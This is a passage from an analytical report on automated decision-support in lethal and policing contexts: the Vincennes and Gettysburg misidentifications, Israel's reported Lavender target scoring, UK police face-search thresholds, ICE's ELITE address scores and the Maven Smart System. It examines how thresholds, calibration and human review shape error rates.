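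The F-14 identification began when an operator believed a machine's reading that probably belonged to another aircraft, so the record is a poor fit for the idea that people rejected a correct machine. Rogers barely used the machine for the air threat. He kept his screen and cursor on the gunboats and left the text display to operators who were better trained to read it. He learned the altitude from a colleague over a crowded internal voice circuit, so for him the last part of the integration layer was a person speaking.

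The interface explains the IFF error well and the altitude error less well. A trend marker would have let everyone quickly check what the sailor was shouting, but its absence can't explain why his superior ignored a number directly in front of him. Stress and inexperience probably explain more of that. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence had qualified only through on-the-job training, and he pressed the wrong buttons five times while the system was prompting him to select a weapon.

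According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also looked for the flight in the published timetable but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

Fogarty, Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that Rogers never received "the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack. On that view, the default label mattered more than the altitude, because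 it meant the aircraft was treated as hostile until somebody proved otherwise.

The false picture also spread beyond the ship. The regional task force commander approved the engagement without a usable live data link, so he could not check what Vincennes told him. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared that statement with Fogarty's findings.

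### "Unknown" contacts on Gettysburg

Gettysburg had newer equipment. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes it as the most advanced ship of its class and the first to complete a modernisation that included its air defences. The cruiser coordinated air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them. A shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

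On 21 December the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. Gettysburg had not helped plan the attack, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. Commanders sent more jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, an official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

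Several things then went wrong as the jets returned. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) summarises them from the Navy's investigation, published in December 2025. The watch was changing over in the combat information centre. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the ship had to reduce its main radar's coverage. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead had a fault, and so did Gettysburg's IFF. Air Force Times adds that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. When the fighters appeared as "unknown", the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

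TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several IFF failures that the investigation found. The IFF sometimes displayed stale returns, left out Mode 5 (an encrypted military mode), or failed to match its replies to the tracks that the ships shared. The ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF wasn't working. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both the IFF and Link 16 were working.

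Gettysburg fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The first destroyed an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other jets and was approaching the carrier to land. The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18 as the pilot accelerated away. The cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire.

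Elsewhere in the strike group, the legal officer had a better picture and at 11:25 noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on a contact previously identified as a missile. A voice on the radio then said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports, and the crew on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to stop. An immediate order could hardly have saved the first jet. It might have prevented the second shot if it had reached the cruiser within a minute, and it would have protected anyone still in the air.

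### When a broken sensor looks like a silent target

Investigators held the captain responsible and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy had already relieved him in January 2025. The investigators also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, and mentions no equipment faults. The investigators' conclusion, as TWZ quotes it, does include the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, although The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed.

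The Navy's spending suggests that it takes the equipment problems seriously. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on fixing deficiencies in Aegis. The money covers several software problems found during two years of combat involving more than 30 ships. Another officer said that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and had appeared across the fleet. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

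The crew needed to know about the fault, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft and 100 missiles approach a ship over a long campaign. With working IFF, 1 percent of the friendly aircraft fail to reply, and so do all the missiles. The crew then sees 110 silent contacts, of which 91 percent are missiles. If the IFF is down, all 1,100 contacts are silent and only 9 percent are missiles. If it misses half of the friendly replies, 17 percent of the silent contacts are missiles. The word "unknown" on the screen is accurate in all three cases, but a crew that believes the equipment is working will treat each silent contact as a probable missile.

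A display can prevent this by distinguishing a contact that did not answer from one that the ship could not properly query. It can also show how old a reply is and where it came from. Stale returns on Gettysburg could make an earlier picture of the sky look current, and the indicator on Vincennes showed a reply from the airfield as if it came from an aircraft already over the sea. Similarly, if a model finds no threat because a data feed has failed, the integration layer has to report the failure along with the empty result.

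A warning light alone would not have been enough. Gettysburg's systems failed so often that the crew might have learned to ignore the light, and information about the failures was not moving properly up the chain of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

### The Navy's preference for human judgement

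A month before the shootdown, Kahn and colleagues had published a comparison of how the Army and Navy organised trust in Patriot and Aegis. Aegis offers nearly the same range of modes as Patriot, from identifying every track by hand to fully automatic firing, but the services differ in doctrine, staffing and training. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying a track, and they could do so by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode.

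The paper describes the Navy's approach as a bias towards the human, and concludes that organisational efforts to reduce automation bias can work. It adds that they don't remove the risk, and gives Vincennes as an example of people failing to interpret a system's output or trust it appropriately.

The Gettysburg incident weakens the case for the Navy's approach, but it doesn't show that Patriot's would have been better. Unlike the Patriot crews, the Gettysburg's crew did not defer to a wrong classification. But they trusted their IFF and data link more than they should have, which is automation bias in a service that trains its sailors to doubt their equipment. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned that the IFF "may be functioning improperly", but that warning is of little use to someone who can't tell when it applies.

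The Navy's approach also depends on people who know the plan and will challenge one another, and too few people aboard Gettysburg did either that night. Ships in the Red Sea faced more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks, but without a count of the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone, it is harder to judge how often such teams get it right, and nobody can compare the Navy's error rate with the Army's.

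When a contact did not reply to IFF, the 1991 manual called for as many aircraft as possible to investigate it. If there was no time for that, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that instruction could have fired on the same two jets.

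## Lavender in Gaza: a movable cut-off and a short approval

Patriot and Aegis gave their crews labels without probabilities. Lavender, an Israeli military intelligence program, reportedly gives almost everyone in the Gaza Strip a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Officers who used it in the war that began in October 2023 have said anonymously that the army turned those scores into a list of people to bomb in their homes. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this and call Lavender a database.

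Most public information about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its partner Local Call, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. The main article, Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (+972 Magazine, 2024), draws on interviews with six intelligence officers.

### From a score to a target

According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. In its own investigation, published in December 2024, The Washington Post reported that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

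A man who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on such examples will tend to give other civil defence workers high scores. Raising the cut-off won't fix this, because the model's score measures something broader than membership of an armed group.

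A score of 70 makes someone a target only if somebody has decided that 70 is high enough. The head of the military's AI centre, known as "Col. Yoav", described this step in a 2023 lecture: "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He did not name the system. Abraham presents it as a machine like Lavender, while Nadibaidze and colleagues think Yoav's remarks that year resemble accounts of Where's Daddy?, a program that tracks people already on a list.

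The cut-off reportedly changed with the demand for targets. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days when nobody's score was high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but B. said the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the list included police and civil defence staff. It remains unclear who approved the lower cut-offs.

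The pressure for more targets may have started with Israel's political leaders. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Many of these came from another system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites.

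The cost rule for thresholds sets the cut-off according to the harm from each kind of error, and the cut-off then determines the number of targets. If B. is right, commanders instead set the cut-off to produce the number of targets they wanted, and that determined the error rate.

### What 10 percent of 37,000 means

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had been right about 90 percent of them. The officers said the army then allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

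If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. If it rated all 2.3 million residents, that would be about one in 600 of those who were not militants. If it had wrongly marked one in 300 instead, the list would have contained 7,400 false names alongside the same 33,300 correct ones, making it 82 percent correct.

The figure of 3,700 assumes that the sample's accuracy held for the whole list, which is doubtful if the cut-off moved. Suppose the staff drew their sample when the list had 25,000 names, and a lower cut-off later added 12,000 people, of whom only 70 percent were militants. The list would then wrongly include 6,100 people (2,500 from the original list and 3,600 from the additions), or about 16 percent, and the 90 percent accuracy figure would apply only to the original list. Sampling error matters less. With a sample of 300, it alone would plausibly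 place the number of people wrongly listed between about 2,400 and 5,000.

It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Abraham first describes the 90 percent as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later treats it as accuracy in identifying members of Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. If one in ten of the names counted as correct belonged to a civilian employee, there would be 3,330 more errors, for a total of about 7,000.

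Errors could also arise after a person was scored. Programs such as "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked person appeared to have entered his home. B. said that most mistakes happened because the target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. A sample check of names would not find these errors. The Washington Post reported that the IDF also used facial recognition to match photographs of people in their homes, which could catch some of these errors. A soldier said the matches seemed accurate, but some colleagues worried that nobody had confirmed the people were still active militants.

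The army did not attack everyone on the list, so none of these totals counts the people wrongly killed. B. said "we took out thousands of people". Another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with Abraham's report that the army approved the lists about two weeks into the war. The totals also leave out everyone else in a target's house. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so even a strike on a correctly identified man could kill mostly civilians.

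### Twenty seconds

According to the officers, the only required check on a junior target was whether he was a man. The armed groups were believed to have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate review of expected civilian deaths followed.

This check could not detect when Lavender had marked a man by mistake. Even if half of the 3,700 wrongly marked people had been women, 1,850 men would have passed it.

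The officers described following a rule more than a habit of mind such as automation bias. They knew the system made errors, and the army required them to check for only one kind, a target who was a woman. A more sceptical officer following the same rule would have approved the same men. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) warns that legal scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence, and his own experiment on strike approvals did not find it. His result doesn't conflict with the officers' accounts, since people can distrust a recommendation and still follow an order to accept it.

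One officer defended the short check by saying that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. By a rough calculation, 300 people could check 37,000 names in about 41 minutes at 20 seconds a name, while an hour a name would take each of them about 123 hours, or ten 12-hour shifts. The real time would have been longer, because not all of them were analysts and they had other targets to vet. Even so, it looks possible to have spent an hour on each name and finished within weeks, if commanders had been willing to wait.

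B. also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". That is a reason not to let angry people choose targets unaided, but it doesn't justify leaving the mechanism's choices unchecked.

An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. "Everything was treated as the same," one said. An internal audit had found that some of the military's Arabic-language tools misinterpreted key slang. A commander who didn't know a finding came from software had no reason to ask whether slang had been misinterpreted.

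The estimate of civilian harm could be just as opaque. One soldier described software that compared the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower with the number of people thought to live in the area. A building showed green if its estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, which was low enough to pass it to a commander for a decision. A building with 40 residents could therefore show green with an estimated ten people at home. The method missed people whose phones were off and children without phones. If it missed half the people present, the same building could show green with 20 people inside.

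### The military's denial

In its April 2024 reply to The Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In June 2024 the IDF published a longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated on 19 October 2026. In that statement, the IDF maintains that neither Lavender nor the Gospel can be the sole basis for a target, and that such tools make analysts' work more accurate.

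| | Anonymous officers | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's function | Scores people for likely membership of an armed group | Organises and connects existing intelligence |
| List of people to attack | Up to 37,000 names | No such list |
| Review of a target | At times, only whether he was a man | An analyst's independent examination and an authorised officer's approval |
| Civilian harm | A fixed number accepted for each junior militant | Assessed separately for each strike |

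The IDF and the officers agree that Lavender exists, that it holds linked information about suspected militants, and that a person approves each strike. Much of the IDF's reply is about what its directives require, which doesn't rule out the officers' claim that practice was looser for a time. But the IDF also says that an analyst always identifies the target, which directly contradicts the officers.

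The evidence is stronger for some of the officers' claims than for others. Abraham's sources and three people who spoke to The Washington Post all described the score, so it is hard to believe that Lavender was only a database. Four of Abraham's six officers gave the figure of 37,000. One person also told The Washington Post that at certain times analysts needed to confirm only that the target was male. But the claim that officers lowered the cut-off on slow days rests mainly on B., as does the figure of 20 seconds. All these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both outlets.

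*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) offers a way to reconcile the accounts. In Nadibaidze and colleagues' summary, Lavender was meant to be a repository where analysts could look up persons of interest, but the army may have used it in practice to validate targets. This would explain the word "database", but not the denial that any system predicts who is a militant. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

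### New accounts in 2025 and 2026

The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that Israel routinely ran its AI systems at confidence levels as low as 80 percent, and described the 20-second review as an established procedure. The 80 percent figure and the earlier 90 percent could both be correct. If the score is well calibrated and the cut-off is 80, everyone on the list has at least an 80 percent chance of being a militant, so the average could well be 90. About one in five of the people just above the cut-off would still be misidentified. It is unknown whether Lavender's scores were calibrated.

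In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities. That is four times as many witnesses as in the Lavender article, but the filmmakers had already published some of the testimony, so the film is only partly new evidence. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects more specifically that intelligence officers see only part of the targeting process and that their estimates are inputs to a commander's decision. This does limit what the witnesses can know, but a commander who receives a name without its score or source can't easily correct an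 earlier error.

Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing and that AI gave them the means, because each strike could look lawful on its own while the total was enormous. Shereshevsky raises a related concern about lawful strikes, arguing that armies used to hold back partly because they could not find every permissible target and that faster software removes that limit. He leaves open whether an army without such software would have destroyed less.

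### The same scores with different rules

Developers built Lavender in 2020, and officers said the army used it only as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. According to The Washington Post, a Lavender prediction originally needed support from two pieces of intelligence from human sources. The army reduced this to one at the start of the war, and in some cases soldiers attacked with none.

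Suppose the list has 37,000 names, of which 90 percent are correct, and that each human check confirms 95 percent of the real militants and 20 percent of the people marked by mistake. With no check, 3,700 wrong names remain. One check leaves 740, and a second, independent check leaves about 150. Two checks also remove about 3,250 real militants, so a commander whose priority is to miss nobody may object. If both checks rely on the same informant or phone records, the second will catch far fewer errors.

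These confirmation rates are invented, but the model is identical in all three cases. Testing Lavender alone would have given the same result before and after the army dropped a check. An inspector would have needed to know the cut-off and review rule in force on a given day to notice the change.

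## Police face search in Britain and immigration enforcement in the United States

Police in Britain can also change the cut-off for a match, and a government laboratory has published the error rates at several settings. Their software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, an intelligence system that forces across the UK share. In late 2024 police leaders raised the cut-off because the software too often picked out the wrong people, especially when the picture showed a woman or a Black person. They reversed the decision the following month because forces were getting fewer leads.

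In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses a Palantir map that shows agents possible targets and a confidence score for each person's address. Even an accurate score can mislead agents who think it measures something other than confidence in the address.

### How a face search works

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, bought the face-matching algorithm from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates police forces, together provide the database. Cognitec is therefore the developer, and the Home Office and the NPCC share the integrator's role.

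The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes the procedure. Police take a still from a security camera, phone or doorbell, and a trained operator submits it as the "probe" image. The software returns the custody photographs that look most like it, and the operator compares the faces by eye. If the operator sees a match, an investigating officer looks again and must find other evidence before acting. Police treat the result as intelligence, meaning a lead, not as evidence.

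Two settings, the maximum list length and the face-match threshold, determine what the operator sees. The threshold is the similarity score a photograph must reach to appear on the list. The score measures resemblance on the algorithm's own scale, so 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance that both pictures show the same person. The threshold matters most when the suspect is not in the database. Anyone listed is then the wrong person, and without a threshold the software would still return a full list.

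### Error rates at five settings

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Researchers photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, then searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the collection included the volunteer's own photograph, and the software ranked it first in all but three with no threshold set. In another 3,914 searches, the researchers left that photograph out, so any result was a mistake.

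| Threshold | Right person found, if present | Wrong person returned, if absent: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

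News reports mostly quoted the row for 0.80. The 5.5 percent for Black people in that row is an average of 9.9 percent for women and 0.4 percent for men. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent.

How biased the software looks also depends on whether one compares the ratio of error rates or the difference between them. At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return a wrong person as a search for a white woman (9.9 against 0.1 percent). At 0.70 it was only five times as likely, but the difference had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57, so many more people would come under suspicion.

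At a threshold of 0.90, the software no longer made false matches, but it missed 13 percent of the Black volunteers who were in the collection, compared with 9 percent of the white volunteers and 2 percent of the Asian volunteers.

A false match harms someone in the database, usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the footage. The laboratory estimated that if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests, Black women would make up 9 percent of the wrong people at the top of the list at a threshold of 0.70, although they account for 1 percent of arrests. White men, who account for 69 percent of arrests, would make up 29 percent. The laboratory also found that whom police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. When it assumed equal numbers of searches for every group, Black women's share rose to 37 percent.

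These results are a better guide to how errors change with the threshold than to how often errors occur in police work. The police database is about 100 times larger than the test collection, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike. The database also has a different mix of people, and police often have much worse pictures than the laboratory did.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

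*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey (Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, December 2025), draws on internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from a review by the same laboratory. The NPCC ordered a match threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was giving results "of limited benefit".

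The higher threshold removed three quarters of the results, but not necessarily three quarters of the useful leads. If police pictures were as clear as the laboratory's and the higher threshold was 0.90, the software would find 92 percent of the suspects who were in the database and return nobody else. Results in 14 of every 100 searches would then mean that about 15 of the 100 suspects were in the database. At the lower setting, 56 searches returned somebody, but at most 15 could have returned the right person, so at least 41 would have returned only wrong people. The higher threshold would have lost about one real lead in every 100 searches.

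With blurred pictures, the right person also gets a lower score, so a strict threshold removes real suspects along with strangers. At the opposite extreme, if all 56 lists included the right person, police lost 42 real leads per 100 searches. Finding the actual loss would require counting how often a candidate turned out to be the person in the picture. The NPCC's percentages don't show this, because a list of strangers counts as a success.

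The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office has written that, at the operational setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate is 99.0 percent at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4 percent at 0.85. If the Home Office took its figure from the same test, the operational threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between ethnic groups are large.

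More recent figures also suggest a low threshold. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a seller of face-comparison software, police inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. The figure before the change was 56 percent, although the inspectors and the NPCC may have counted differently.

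The NPCC moved the threshold twice, each time changing how it weighed false matches against missed suspects. It did not tell the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), about the bias behind the first change. Police chiefs had known about the bias for 14 months when deputy commissioner Emily Keaney wrote, in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), that her office had heard of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

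### Two people check every match

In its defence, the Home Office says trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. If they always rejected the wrong faces, a low threshold would waste only police time, and it might help them catch a violent offender whose blurred image scores 0.7. That possibility is a good reason to want a longer list when a serious crime has no other leads.

But the operator's task is harder than comparing two faces chosen at random, because the software has searched 19 million photographs for the ones most like the suspect. An innocent person at the top of the list may therefore resemble the suspect closely. The investigating officer then looks at the same two pictures and may make the same mistake as the operator. Evidence of where the person was at the time of the offence is a much more independent check.

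In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Wilding and Booth describe a case in which the visual check failed. Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, and a face search matched the suspect with Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer who lives 100 miles away in Southampton. Officers handcuffed him at home and held him for nearly ten hours, although he offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. Choudhury has a beard, and said the man in the footage was clean-shaven and looked about ten years younger.

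The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying it was based on officers' "own visual assessment" after the match. It had also told Choudhury that the arrest might have resulted from bias in the technology. Both statements can be true, because the officers made their own judgement about a face that the software had selected.

Choudhury was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept his photograph. They have now taken a second one, and he fears it will lead to more false matches.

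In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its findings on these searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the findings. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence. Some made too few other enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the match that they took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

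The laboratory could not have found any of this by testing the algorithm, because its study expressly left out what operators do with the results. The warning that a match is only a lead depended on training and guidance, and some people who received a match did not get the warning.

### What the Home Office and police have done since

The Home Office asked for the inspection when it published the test in December 2025, and police reissued their existing training and guidance. Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on facial recognition, said in response to the inspectors that police remained committed to "ethical, proportionate and responsible use" and were pleased that the report recognised the technology's possibilities.

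The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm, which it planned to introduce in 2026. A companion Home Office summary (2025) names the supplier as Idemia. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". In writing, the Home Office claims only that police can use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. That is partly true of the old algorithm too, since the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in its false matches at a setting of 0.85. If forces again ask for more leads, the new algorithm could end up at a setting where its errors vary more between groups. The inspectors still found bias in the algorithm in November.

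Cognitec told Biometric Update, a trade news site, that police were using version 5.5 of its software and that the current version, 5.9, was more accurate and much less biased. If so, some of the false matches happened because the integrator had not updated the model.

In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspection findings, the government promised a law on police use of facial recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. That body could detect a change like the one in 2024 only if it knew the threshold in force, as with Lavender.

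### ELITE and its address score

In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that a tool called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) fills a map with potential deportation targets, and that selecting a person brings up a dossier and a confidence score for their current address. The report, *‘ELITE’*, draws on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony.

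The site later published a version of the user guide. According to the summary in Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, the score runs from 0 to 100, the dossier includes a name, photograph, date of birth and immigration file number, and agents can select several people at once by drawing a shape on the map.

Little is public about how ELITE calculates the score, and the calculation may be a simple formula with no AI in it. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* reports that ELITE uses data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies. The digital rights group EFF points out that the health department's data include records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The public information doesn't show how much weight each source gets, how much less an address counts as it ages, or whether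 anyone has compared the scores with what agents found at the addresses. Without such a comparison, nobody can know whether the score is calibrated.

Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, answered when Fortune (2026) asked how the agency uses ELITE.

Even a perfectly calibrated score would show only how likely it is that a person lives at an address. Whether agents can legally detain that person depends on citizenship, immigration status and any court orders, and a health insurance record can confirm an address without settling any of those. Because the map shows the person as a potential target and the dossier gives a single number labelled "confidence", an agent in a hurry could easily read a 95 as confidence that the person is a valid target.

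Suppose the map shows 100 people, each with a calibrated address score of 90, and the agency is wrong about the legal status of 20 of them. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, agents who visit every address will find 72 people they may lawfully detain and 18 they may not. If better data raise every score to 99, those numbers rise to about 79 and 20, so improving the address score also leads agents to more of the wrongly listed people.

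Raising the face-match threshold in Britain removes wrong people from the list, because the similarity score has some bearing on whether the candidate is the suspect. If ICE visited only addresses with scores above 95, it would go to fewer wrong homes, but the share of wrongly listed people among those it found would stay the same.

The British figure of "over 99 percent" can be misread in a similar way. It is the chance that the software finds a suspect whose photograph police already have, but a reader could mistake it for the chance that a person on the list is the suspect.

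The address score may matter less when agents use ELITE to choose a neighbourhood. Particle.news reports that an ICE officer, testifying under oath about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, said agents used the app to find "target-rich" areas. An agent looking for clusters on a map may never open the individual dossiers, and one resident's score gives no information about the neighbours agents meet on the way. The clusters also depend on which records the government holds. An area where many residents have given their addresses to a health agency could look denser than one where few have, even if the same number of deportable people live in each.

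## The Maven Smart System: from a detected object to a strike order

Palantir, which supplies ICE's map of possible deportation targets, also builds the Maven Smart System, the map that the US military uses to find and attack targets. A user can pick out a vehicle in a drone's video, choose a weapon and order the strike from one screen. The system detects objects with trained models rather than written rules like Patriot's, and it now also uses language models. Maven is therefore a much better guide than Patriot or Aegis to what happens to a modern model's output, though the Pentagon has published little about how well the system works.

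When Project Maven began in 2017, the Pentagon only wanted software to find people and vehicles in drone video, because drones were recording more than analysts could watch. The first models went to special operations troops in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes this account from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

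Cameron Stanley, now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, blames the early failure on workflow. According to Pirate Wires, he said the models could already detect cars and people, but a military that worked with whiteboards, slides and email could not use the detections. The troops' experience partly supports him, because with a contractor's help they later found the detections sometimes useful, even though more than half were still wrong. Detections this unreliable can help someone who needs only a hint about where to look.

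### Four parts and their suppliers

The fullest public description of the current platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank that reviewed unpublished Palantir documents. The paper distinguishes the platform from the detectors that feed it.

| Part | What it does | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | Find and label objects in images and video | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), with contractors |
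| Data fusion | Puts the feeds on one map | Palantir |
| Ranking of strike options | Proposes and orders ways to attack a target | Palantir |
| Language models | Search documents, answer questions, suggest plans | AI companies, through Palantir's software |

Palantir therefore integrates detectors that it mostly did not develop. Other companies do some of this integration at individual headquarters. *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI* cites a job posting by the contractor CACI for a Maven "Operations Integrator" at US Southern Command, who would modernise the picture that commanders use to make decisions.

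US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. By March 2026 the military was using Maven in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable funding. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

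Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, and CSIS used that rate to project about 80,000 users by May 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports a Marine Corps count of about 5,500 Marines using Maven in a single month in the summer of 2026. Since October, any Marine command can have accounts.

### The steps on the screen

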